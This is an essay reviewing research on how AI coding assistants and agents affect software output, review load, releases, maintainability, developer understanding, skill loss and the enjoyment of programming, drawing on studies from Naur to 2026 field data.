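The choice of measure can change the answer even for one developer in one week. Suppose a developer without AI builds two features in 40 hours, each as one pull request of 300 lines. With AI, the developer also builds two features in 40 hours, but each has 450 lines split across two pull requests. The number of pull requests has doubled and lines of code are up by half, but the time per feature hasn't changed. The work may be worth more if the AI version has better tests, or less if the extra lines are padding. The developer might also be less tired on Friday, which none of these numbers measure.

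Wittig and colleagues found that studies based on people's opinions were largely positive, while those with objective or statistically tested measurements had many more neutral and negative results. METR's early-2025 trial produced both kinds of result from the same 16 developers, who estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time but took 19% longer when they used it.

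## From more code to finished and maintained software

Timing single tasks doesn't measure how much more software a company ends up with. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, then specifying, reviewing, merging, releasing and maintaining changes still limit how much work gets finished.

Suppose a team submits 40 pull requests a week and has time to review 45. If agents raise submissions by 25%, to 50 a week, the team can merge only 45, or 12.5% more than before. The backlog then grows by five a week and reaches about 40 after two months. Researchers call the limit on review time the review bottleneck. The team can escape it by reviewing less carefully, having more people review, or submitting less.

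### Companies that adopted agents earlier and later

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for such a bottleneck in the records of 718 companies. The data came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar meetings and Jira tasks.

The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a company after adoption with the change over the same months at companies without the tool. If pull requests rose by 30% at the adopters and 10% at the others, they would attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to the tool. This is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because adoption dates depend heavily on how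 long a company takes to complete security checks, legal approval and small pilots.

| Outcome | Effect of autocomplete and chat | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more, not significant | 30% more |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more |
| Completed issues and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |

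An issue in Jira is one piece of work, such as a bug to fix. Chen and Stratton counted an issue once its code was running in production. This count would miss a gain if developers with agents took on bigger issues, so they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. They found no change in the average predicted time.

Finished work may still have risen by up to 12%, which for a company with 100 engineers would be like gaining 12 more. But pull requests rose by 23%, so at most about half of that increase reached finished work.

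Review seems to have absorbed much of the rest. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If each review took 10% longer, the invented team above could review only 41 pull requests a week, one more than it merged before it had agents.

An earlier version of the study, based on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, gave a milder picture. Jellyfish summarised it as showing that code quality did not seem to suffer. The later version covers more companies and reports the heavier reviewing specifically for agents.

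The effects on individual users could be larger than these figures. Chen and Stratton count a company as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool, which lowers the average effect. Agents also began to spread only in early 2025, so few companies in the data had used them for much more than a year.

Chen and Stratton found no detectable effect on jobs. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its number of engineers, so an average cut of one engineer in ten would still be within the margin of error.

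### From lines of code to releases

On GitHub, the gains from AI tools also shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. It matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI in recent data use it privately.

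They distinguished autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone and return a pull request. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly count | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
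| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents added, and 180% with all three kinds of tool, while releases rose by only 30%. The 140% and 180% figures add up the separate increases for each kind of tool, so they don't come from following one group of developers through all three.

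The large rise in lines of code is the least informative figure, since agents often write longer code for the same function. The later counts are harder to inflate this way. Developers could still raise the commit count by splitting their work into smaller commits, but lines per commit didn't fall.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the tool's estimated effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits settled about 23% higher after developers began using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, but showed no lasting rise after developers bought GitHub's paid plan. So busy periods may explain part of the 109% increase for supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

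The increase in releases differed greatly between tools. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while users of Copilot's supervised agent and of Codex made almost no more than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was better or attracted more skilled developers. They also have no direct measure of quality, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

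### Why more code adds so little output

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so AI output is a poor replacement for that effort. With this value, a simple formula for finished output is:

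Y = [0.5A^(−3) + 0.5H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, A is the work that AI speeds up, and H is the work that people still do, such as reviewing. All three equal 1 before AI. The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The equal weights of 0.5 are illustrative.

If AI doubles A and people do the same amount of work as before, the bracket is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and Y is 0.5625^(−1/3) = 1.21, so doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by just under 26%. As A grows, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, so more code alone can't raise output by more than 26%. When A doubles, output doubles only if H doubles too.

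In their own version, Demirer and colleagues give the earlier stage a weight of 0.75 and apply the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases. They chose the weight and the elasticity to fit the autocomplete data. Starting from the 228% rise in lines, the formula gives the following increases:

| Stage | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
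| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Replacing the 228% with an unlimited supply of code would still raise releases by less than 10%. For supervised agents, the formula underestimates the increases in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds, because these agents also help with later stages, such as bundling changes into commits and describing them for reviewers. A tool that helped people decide what to build, or check what was built, could therefore add more finished software than one that wrote code even faster.

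Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. Its most important simplification is to assume that people don't change how they spend their time. If coding took half the week before AI, and unlimited code freed all of that time for the remaining work, H would double. Output in the simple formula would then be 2 × 1.26 = 2.52 times the original, compared with 1.26 times when H stays fixed.

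Thomas Kwa of METR allows for this shift in a similar formula and concludes that AI and human work replace each other more easily. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, with an elasticity of 0.3, they could reach that figure only if AI made coding 114 times as fast, and they would then spend 3.5% of their time coding. He finds this implausible and puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher, which would mean that researchers get about 2.8 times as much done.

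That estimate assumes new lines of code are as useful as old ones. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough figure from METR's early-2025 trial, Kwa's estimate falls to about twice as much work done. It would fall further if many of the new lines came from task substitution and were barely useful. Kwa presents the result as a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. AI researchers who run many experiments may also have fewer steps between code and result than a team that sells software to banks.

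### More apps, but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps came out each month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 to 13,000 a month. On Google Play, new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month, then recovered to around 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no similar increase.

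Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google Play stayed roughly level as the number of apps grew, while Chrome's continued an earlier decline. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

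The researchers conclude that the extra apps brought users little benefit, even by giving some people niche apps that suit them better. The growing share of failures doesn't quite establish that. If the number of new Apple apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still grows by a third. Some of those apps may suit a few people very well without adding to total use, because people have limited time for apps.

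The apps may be worse, or they may be as good as before but harder to find among so many others. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Neither explanation covers the small programs that people commonly write with coding agents for their own use and never publish.

### Who gains, and what a better model adds

Trials of autocomplete found the largest gains among less experienced developers. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. Daniotti et al. (2026), published in *Science*, instead found larger gains among more experienced developers.

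Daniotti et al. trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers up to the end of 2024. By then, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States. By comparing the same American developers at different times, they estimate that going from no AI-written functions to 29% raised commits by 3.6%. Experienced developers gained 6.2%. Newcomers showed no significant gain, although they used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% among the most experienced.

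Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced people spot mistakes in generated code faster. Part of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. A developer with ten years' experience who seldom publishes code counts as inactive for Demirer and colleagues but as experienced for Daniotti et al. A percentage gain is also easier to reach from a low base, since someone who makes one commit a week doubles their output with one more. The 3.6% estimate is likely too low, because the program sometimes misclassifies code and the estimate predates agents.

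In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the sudden loss of a model to test whether better models widen the gains. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5, three days after its release. For the next 19 days, most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test made of real coding tasks. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who never used it.

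With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the suspension, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also compared developers who switched to a newer Claude model in 2026 with developers who did not. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

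However, the share of merged requests could hardly have risen, because developers who switched were already getting 94.5% of their requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 requests from the Fable 5 analysis, the developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in this data therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied. The weekly count is a better measure, but a week on either side of a switch gives developers little time to change how much work they take on.

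METR's pilot doesn't contradict this, though people in it worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. People can finish a fixed task sooner without merging more changes in a week if they use the saved time for something else or run out of changes worth making. Review can't have held these developers back much, since hardly anyone reviewed their work. A better model can still increase output. Demirer and colleagues report that early Claude Code users made many more commits once Opus 4.5 arrived in late 2025.

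### Delivery speed and stability

DORA's annual survey uses four main measures of software delivery: how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure, and how quickly the team restores service. The latest edition, Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025), is based on a survey conducted from 13 June to 21 July 2025.

In 2024, teams that used more AI delivered more slowly. In 2025, such teams delivered faster, but their software was still less stable, according to RedMonk's (2025) account of the survey. Nathen Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that higher throughput often came with lower stability. He told TechTarget that he was not surprised, because teams under pressure to move faster tend to deal with stability later.

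A hypothetical team releases 20 changes a week, and 5% of them cause a failure, so it has one failure a week. With AI, it releases 30 changes a week and 10% cause a failure, so it has three. If each failure takes eight hours to repair, weekly repair time rises from 8 hours to 24. The team delivers 27 working changes a week instead of 19, but its customers experience three times as many failures.

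DORA's figures are self-reported at a single point in time, so they can't establish that AI caused the instability. Heavy pressure to deliver may lead teams both to adopt AI and to release unstable software. The survey is also dated for this purpose, because 61% of its respondents had never worked with an agent, as the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins points out in an interview with Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*.

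DORA cancelled its 2026 survey (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*), so no newer edition will settle the matter. In May 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report's main pattern is that productivity dips in the first one to three months and then rises. A study that measures output soon after adoption could therefore miss some of the later gain.

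Some companies are rebuilding the steps after coding to keep up with the volume of code. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, so it changed its testing, its ability to undo faulty releases, and its automated maintenance, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Riggins notes that Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, and that it replaced Git, the standard system for storing versions of code, because Git couldn't handle the volume. Riggins also asks what all those changes are for, which the number of merges doesn't show.

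Faros, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, says its customers are shipping more features and completing more initiatives than at any earlier point in its data. Nielsen (2026), who quotes this finding in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, objects that nothing ties these increases to customers' success. A record high is also weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's comparison, since growing companies tend to ship more every year with or without AI.

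### Whether other developers can maintain the code

Developers call shortcuts that save time now but make later changes slower technical debt. One example is copying a block of code instead of reusing it. Code smells are the visible signs of these problems.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI makes code harder for the next developer to work on. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who developed them further without AI.

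The new participants took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether the solution they inherited had been written with or without AI. The quality score came from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and penalises more than 25 kinds of code smell. The participants with AI in the first phase had typically taken 30.7% less time, and this didn't slow the next developers or worsen their code.

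But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when developers used autocomplete and chat and worked through the code piece by piece. Each new participant also built on a single feature, so problems that accumulate over hundreds of changes, such as five slightly different versions of the same function, could not appear.

A study of real projects is less reassuring about who does the maintenance. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft-owned open-source projects around the preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only some programming languages at first, so the study compared projects in those languages with projects in others.

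Projects in the supported languages received more code, mostly from occasional contributors. The least active of them made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Contributions needed 2.4% more rework before the projects accepted them. The core developers, who know a project best, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in commits to the heavier load of reviewing, but this is probably only part of the explanation. A core developer who made 100 commits and did 100 reviews in some period would now make 81 commits and do about 107 reviews. Each additional review would have to take almost three times as long as a missing commit to fill the time. Core developers may also have left simple work to the newcomers, or spent more time on each review. The study covers a version of Copilot that is now five years old, and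 it measures a shift in effort from writing code to checking it, which may not make experienced people less valuable to a project.

### Agent-written code after the merge

Newer studies cover agents, and their results are mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people in the same projects, and followed each merged change for 90 days. It measured fault-prone patterns, structure, later rewriting and how often projects undid the change. On several of these measures, the agents differed more from each other than from people. A team's experience with one agent may therefore be a poor guide to another.

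Other findings are less favourable to AI. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 63% more code smells in AI-generated code than in human code. It also describes a project-level study in which development sped up for a while, but warnings from automatic checks and growing complexity later slowed it down. If that is typical, a trial that ends after a few weeks will measure the speedup but not the later slowdown.

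*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced problems introduced by about 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects to see whether they remained in the latest version. It concludes that AI code creates hidden maintenance work. Because the sample consists of AI-written commits, the study is better evidence that such problems persist than that people would have left fewer.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) comes closest to measuring the difficulty of building on agents' work. Agents had to make a second change on top of one written by either a person or an agent. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, agents more often did worse on the second change when an agent had written the first.

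Ordinary measures of tidy code explained little of the difference. The clearest sign was that the agent's version behaved slightly differently from the human one. For example, a person's function might return an empty list for a customer without orders, while an agent's might return nothing, causing the next piece of code to fail when it tries to count the orders.

Cuadron and Gupta found almost no disadvantage in building on agent code that had passed hidden tests. The two results are consistent if most of the harm comes from such differences in behaviour, since thorough tests would catch many of them. In that case, good tests would help later maintenance more than asking the agent for tidier code.

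### The objection that nobody has maintained such code for long

Refusers can accept every favourable result so far and still say it is too early to know the long-term effects. Companies keep some programs running for decades, while agents have been in wide use for less than two years. *Not All Agents Are Equal* covers 90 days, and *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* covers two changes in a row. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), another group's plan for a study not yet completed, calls the long-term effects on maintainability largely unexplored.

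In *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a developer had AI write several medium-sized programs and then studied the results. One was a web application for preparing image data. After many small requests, it had half a dozen functions that each fetched some data, added to it and showed a page. Each function made sense alone, but the AI had arranged nearly the same steps differently every time. As a result, the developer found the functions hard to read and felt increasingly dependent on the AI to change anything.

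When asked to tidy up, the AI failed to recognise what the functions had in common. The developer then did it by hand in under an hour, cutting the code to a tenth of its size and making the next half dozen pages trivial to write. The example supports the objection, since the AI had multiplied the code without any single change looking bad. It also shows that a skilled person can clear up such a mess quickly while the program is small. Nobody has tested for long whether that still works at a million lines.

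Users of agents reply that the old reasons for tidy code matter less now, because an agent can read messy code without getting bored and repair it easily. This argument has some merit, since agents do well at long mechanical changes with good tests, which make up much of software upkeep, and Spotify has automated some of its maintenance. Models have also improved quickly, so next year's agents might be able to handle programs that this year's cannot.

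The evidence against the reply is that agents, too, did worse on code that agents had written. In the web application, the AI that wrote the repetitive functions couldn't merge them.

Savings on repairs also have to make up for having more code to maintain. In the companies Chen and Stratton studied, agents raised the lines of code added by 30% and finished work by at most 12%, so each finished piece of work came with at least 16% more code (1.30 ÷ 1.12 = 1.16). If maintenance costs grow in proportion to the code, the cost per line has to fall by at least 14% to keep the maintenance cost of each finished piece from rising. An agent that halves repair costs would more than achieve this.

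A developer who inherits the same code and works without an agent faces the extra 16% without the offsetting reduction. That includes someone who refuses AI on a team where others use it, and developers at a company that can't send its code to an outside service. The effort of maintaining AI-written code therefore depends partly on whether its maintainers also use AI. Borg and colleagues had people continue by hand from code written with AI, but that was before agents were common. The researchers who studied agent-written changes had only agents build on them. The controlled experiments still don't cover people maintaining an agent's code by hand, which is the case that matters most to developers who refuse AI.

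## Understanding, skill and enjoyment of the work

A developer can accept that AI coding assistants save time and still refuse them. Some believe that people have to write a program to understand it well enough to change it later. Others worry that their own skills may fade without practice and that beginners may never acquire them. Still others like writing code. These arguments are separate, so a developer may be wrong about one and right about another.

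### Why a finished program is not enough

The argument about understanding is much older than AI assistants. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

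According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things:

- explain which part of the real world each part of the program deals with
- justify why each part is the way it is
- recognise how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where the change belongs

The last ability matters most for maintenance. If a shop wants to sell gift vouchers, a programmer with the theory may see that a voucher is a customer balance, which the program already keeps for refunds. A programmer without it may build a separate voucher system, leaving the shop with two sets of balances to keep correct.

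Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers had to extend it for a slightly larger language on another computer. They had the full program text, extensive notes on its design, and advice from the group that wrote it. Still, several of their main proposals were patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure and ignored facilities the notes discussed at length. The original group spotted this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over without the original group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the structure useless.

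Naur thought better documentation would not have solved the problem. Seeing that a voucher is like a refund takes a sense of similarity, and he argued that nobody can write this down as rules, just as nobody can write rules for recognising a face. New programmers acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it. Once all of those people have left, Naur called the program dead, even if it still ran, and he advised a new team to write a new program instead of reconstructing the old theory.

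Naur based this view on experience with a few large programs, and he overstated part of it. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover a theory from documentation alone, but allowed that a new team could rebuild one with great effort, though it would probably differ from the original. His argument also doesn't require programmers to type every line. A developer who designs a change in detail and then has an agent write it may keep most of the theory. The argument is a much stronger objection to merging whole features with little reading, because nobody has ever had the theory of that code.

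Storey (2026), a software engineering researcher, uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of its shared theory. Storey coached a student team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. This is one team with no comparison group, and student projects went wrong in similar ways before AI.

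In *Why I don't use AI coding tools (and why science agrees)* (2026), a developer with about 27 years of programming experience writes that much of the job consists of discussing how to add features to a complicated product more than ten years old, and how long they will take. The developer could not do that for code they had only generated. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help, in this developer's experience, because it will defend any choice and then reverse itself when challenged. The developer once had Claude write matrix calculations, which worked until a tiny change in the requirements. The order of operations had been wrong and had given correct results by coincidence.

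### How well people understand code an agent wrote

Balepur and colleagues tested understanding in the July 2026 experiment in which 54 students built a small game with either an agent or a limited chatbot. After each student submitted the game, the researchers asked them 12 questions about their own code, without advance warning and showing only short extracts from it. Half of the questions tested recall, such as which functions the program contained, and half tested reasoning, such as what an extract was for. Students then had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, using only the limited chatbot for help.

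Students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers conventionally call large. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the page would change if someone edited an extract. These are probably the closest to what a maintainer needs to know, so the overall score may exaggerate the practical harm.

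The agent group was also not clearly better or worse at adding the new features. Its students understood their code less well, but they started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how complete the first version was, the chatbot group did better. That adjustment is unreliable because programming ability affected the first version only in the chatbot group, so a chatbot user whose game was as complete as an agent user's was probably the better programmer. The researchers corrected for ability, but they measured it with a 12-question quiz, which can only give a rough estimate.

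How students used the agent also seemed to matter. Those who accepted its changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through without a separate check. But the first group had also scored higher on the ability quiz, and each of these two groups had only six or seven people. Even the first group scored below the chatbot group's average. Agent users knew they understood less but still preferred the agent, and one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

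Users of assistants have two main replies. The first is that not all code needs to be understood in depth. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, a developer compares lost understanding to money a company borrows to grow. A start-up that doesn't yet know what customers want may reasonably choose speed now and deal with the consequences later, provided it knows the risk. This is a good argument for using assistants on a prototype, but a poor one when a company has to maintain the product for ten more years.

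The other reply is that agents help people understand code they did not write. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, and 42% said they used Claude every day to help them understand existing code. This could help most with programs that Naur would call dead because nobody who understood them is left to ask. An agent can trace how such a program works, though it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

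In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work they previously could not do. But developers can complete unfamiliar work without understanding it. One Anthropic engineer told the company's designers "I just prompted it" after impressing them with a complex user interface.

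### What people learn when they use an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when they work with AI. They recruited 52 developers, mostly freelancers and professionals, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio. All could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

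The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%). The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. A likely reason is that the AI group had less practice with errors, since its typical member ran into one during the tasks and the typical person without AI ran into three.

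Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked some questions first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
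| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The table supports the reply that people can learn by asking a model questions. The people who scored 86% also had the AI write their code. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

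Shen took part in an Anthropic research programme and Tamkin works for the company, so the result goes against their sponsor's commercial interest. The trial covered about an hour of work with an older model, GPT-4o, and participants were told to finish as fast as possible. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because agents require even less participation, but they didn't test this.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) found a similar gap among 55 students who wrote short programs in C with either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT users wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less about them.

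| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall straight after the tasks | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with, but they didn't forget faster. Some of the questions were about details of the tasks, so the results may be weak evidence of general programming skill. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI improved their code but had no significant effect on what they remembered, either immediately or a week later.

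Designing an assistant to teach may reduce the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study of high school mathematics in which ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who had not qualified for two elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release improved less, gaining about 18 fewer rating points (6% of the average gain) for each standard deviation increase in those signs. Among those who had qualified, the link was smaller and not significant. This fits the idea that AI replaces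 practice for some people and adds to it for others, but the effect is small and the measure of AI use is a guess.

### Whether working developers lose skills

No study seems to have tested working developers' skills without AI before and after months of using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on AI and skill, lists only usage data and people's own reports for software engineering. Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same engineers six months apart about their perceptions, but didn't test their skills.

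*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers an explanation for this gap. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. Recruitment would also be difficult. METR struggled to find developers willing to do half their tasks without AI, and a proper test of skill loss would require some developers to work without it for months.

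Refusers often cite evidence from medicine. The developer with 27 years of experience points to a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists objections to the study: it included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, did not fall significantly.

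Results from other professions are mixed. Yao describes a three-month experiment after which patent lawyers did a task without AI. The senior lawyers who had used AI beat the comparison group. The juniors who had used it did no better on average, but more often did either well or badly. Yao also mentions call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant failed, still handled chats faster than before they had it.

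Individual developers report losing skills. In *Using AI Generated Code Will Make You a Bad Programmer*, a developer who can no longer write a valid line of Pascal, the first language they learned, expects the same to happen to anyone who stops writing code. Few people dispute that unused skills fade, but it is unclear how fast they fade with partial use, how quickly they return, and whether developers will still need them. One Anthropic engineer was sure that their skills were fading but thought they would come back if needed. Others occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay in practice.

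### Training beginners

Some senior developers keep assistants away from trainees even though they use them themselves. In *Why I'm not letting the juniors use GenAI for coding*, a developer with more than 25 years of experience illustrates the reason with a script that merged two databases. Both databases numbered their records from 1, so the script had to give records new numbers and update every reference to the old ones. A careful programmer would look up a new number like this:

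```python
new_id = id_mapping[old_id]
```

If the number is missing, the script stops with an error. The model wrote this instead:

```python
new_id = id_mapping.get(old_id, old_id)
```

If the number is missing, this version keeps the old one without warning, even though it may now belong to a different record. The script happened to work because no numbers were missing, but a later change could have made it corrupt the data.

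If a trainee had written that line, the senior developer could ask why and correct the mistaken belief behind it, perhaps that carrying on is always better than crashing. If the trainee had prompted a model for it, there would be no such belief to correct. The trainee could resolve to check more carefully next time, but a beginner doesn't yet know what to look for. In March 2026 the developer added that they had since built substantial projects with agents, but stood by the rule.

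Shen and Tamkin's trial gives this rule some support, because half of the people in the table above used the assistant in ways associated with very low scores. A complete ban goes further than the evidence supports, since people who asked for explanations did much better. A compromise would be to let trainees ask an assistant about concepts but not have it write their code. That would be difficult to enforce, since a quarter or more of the people told to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots used it anyway.

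Beginners may also lose contact with experienced colleagues. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) stressed the importance of teaching juniors to design programs and found it hard to fit AI into that teaching. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. If Naur is right, conversations with senior colleagues also pass on the theory of the program, which general answers from a model wouldn't replace.

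### The comparison with compilers

Some users reply that programmers have lost skills before without much harm. The first programmers wrote instructions very close to the machine's own. Once compilers let people write in languages such as C and Python, most programmers stopped learning the lower level. Several of Anthropic's engineers made this comparison. One was glad to have learned low-level techniques but didn't miss using them. Another pointed out that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of how programs handle memory.

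That loss did little harm because programmers rarely need to read what a compiler produces. The compiler follows fixed rules, and each line of source code has a defined meaning. If the output does something else, the compiler has a bug, and one fix corrects it for everyone. A request in English has no such defined meaning. "List a subscriber's monthly billing dates" doesn't specify what happens to a customer who joins on the 31st, and a model's code may handle that case differently each time.

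Programmers who use a compiler keep the source code and recompile it after each change. With AI agents, they usually keep the generated code and discard the conversation that produced it, so the next developer has to maintain the output directly.

Agents are also far less reliable than compilers. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but a 5% failure rate would be unacceptable in a compiler. Agents would be more like compilers if they made fewer mistakes and teams kept precise specifications and regenerated the code from them. For now, developers still have to check an assistant's code, which takes the same coding skills that relying on it may weaken. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision."

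### People who like writing code

In *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code*, Brennan (2026) argues that people automate tasks whose process they don't value. Brennan uses a dishwasher because only clean dishes matter, but knits by hand because the knitting matters too. Programming is like knitting for Brennan, who fixes bugs in the Linux operating system and enjoys working out how systems behave. Brennan is happy to hand over boilerplate and accepts that coding agents are getting good. The objection is unusual because better agents don't weaken it and, if anything, leave fewer reasons to do the enjoyable part by hand.

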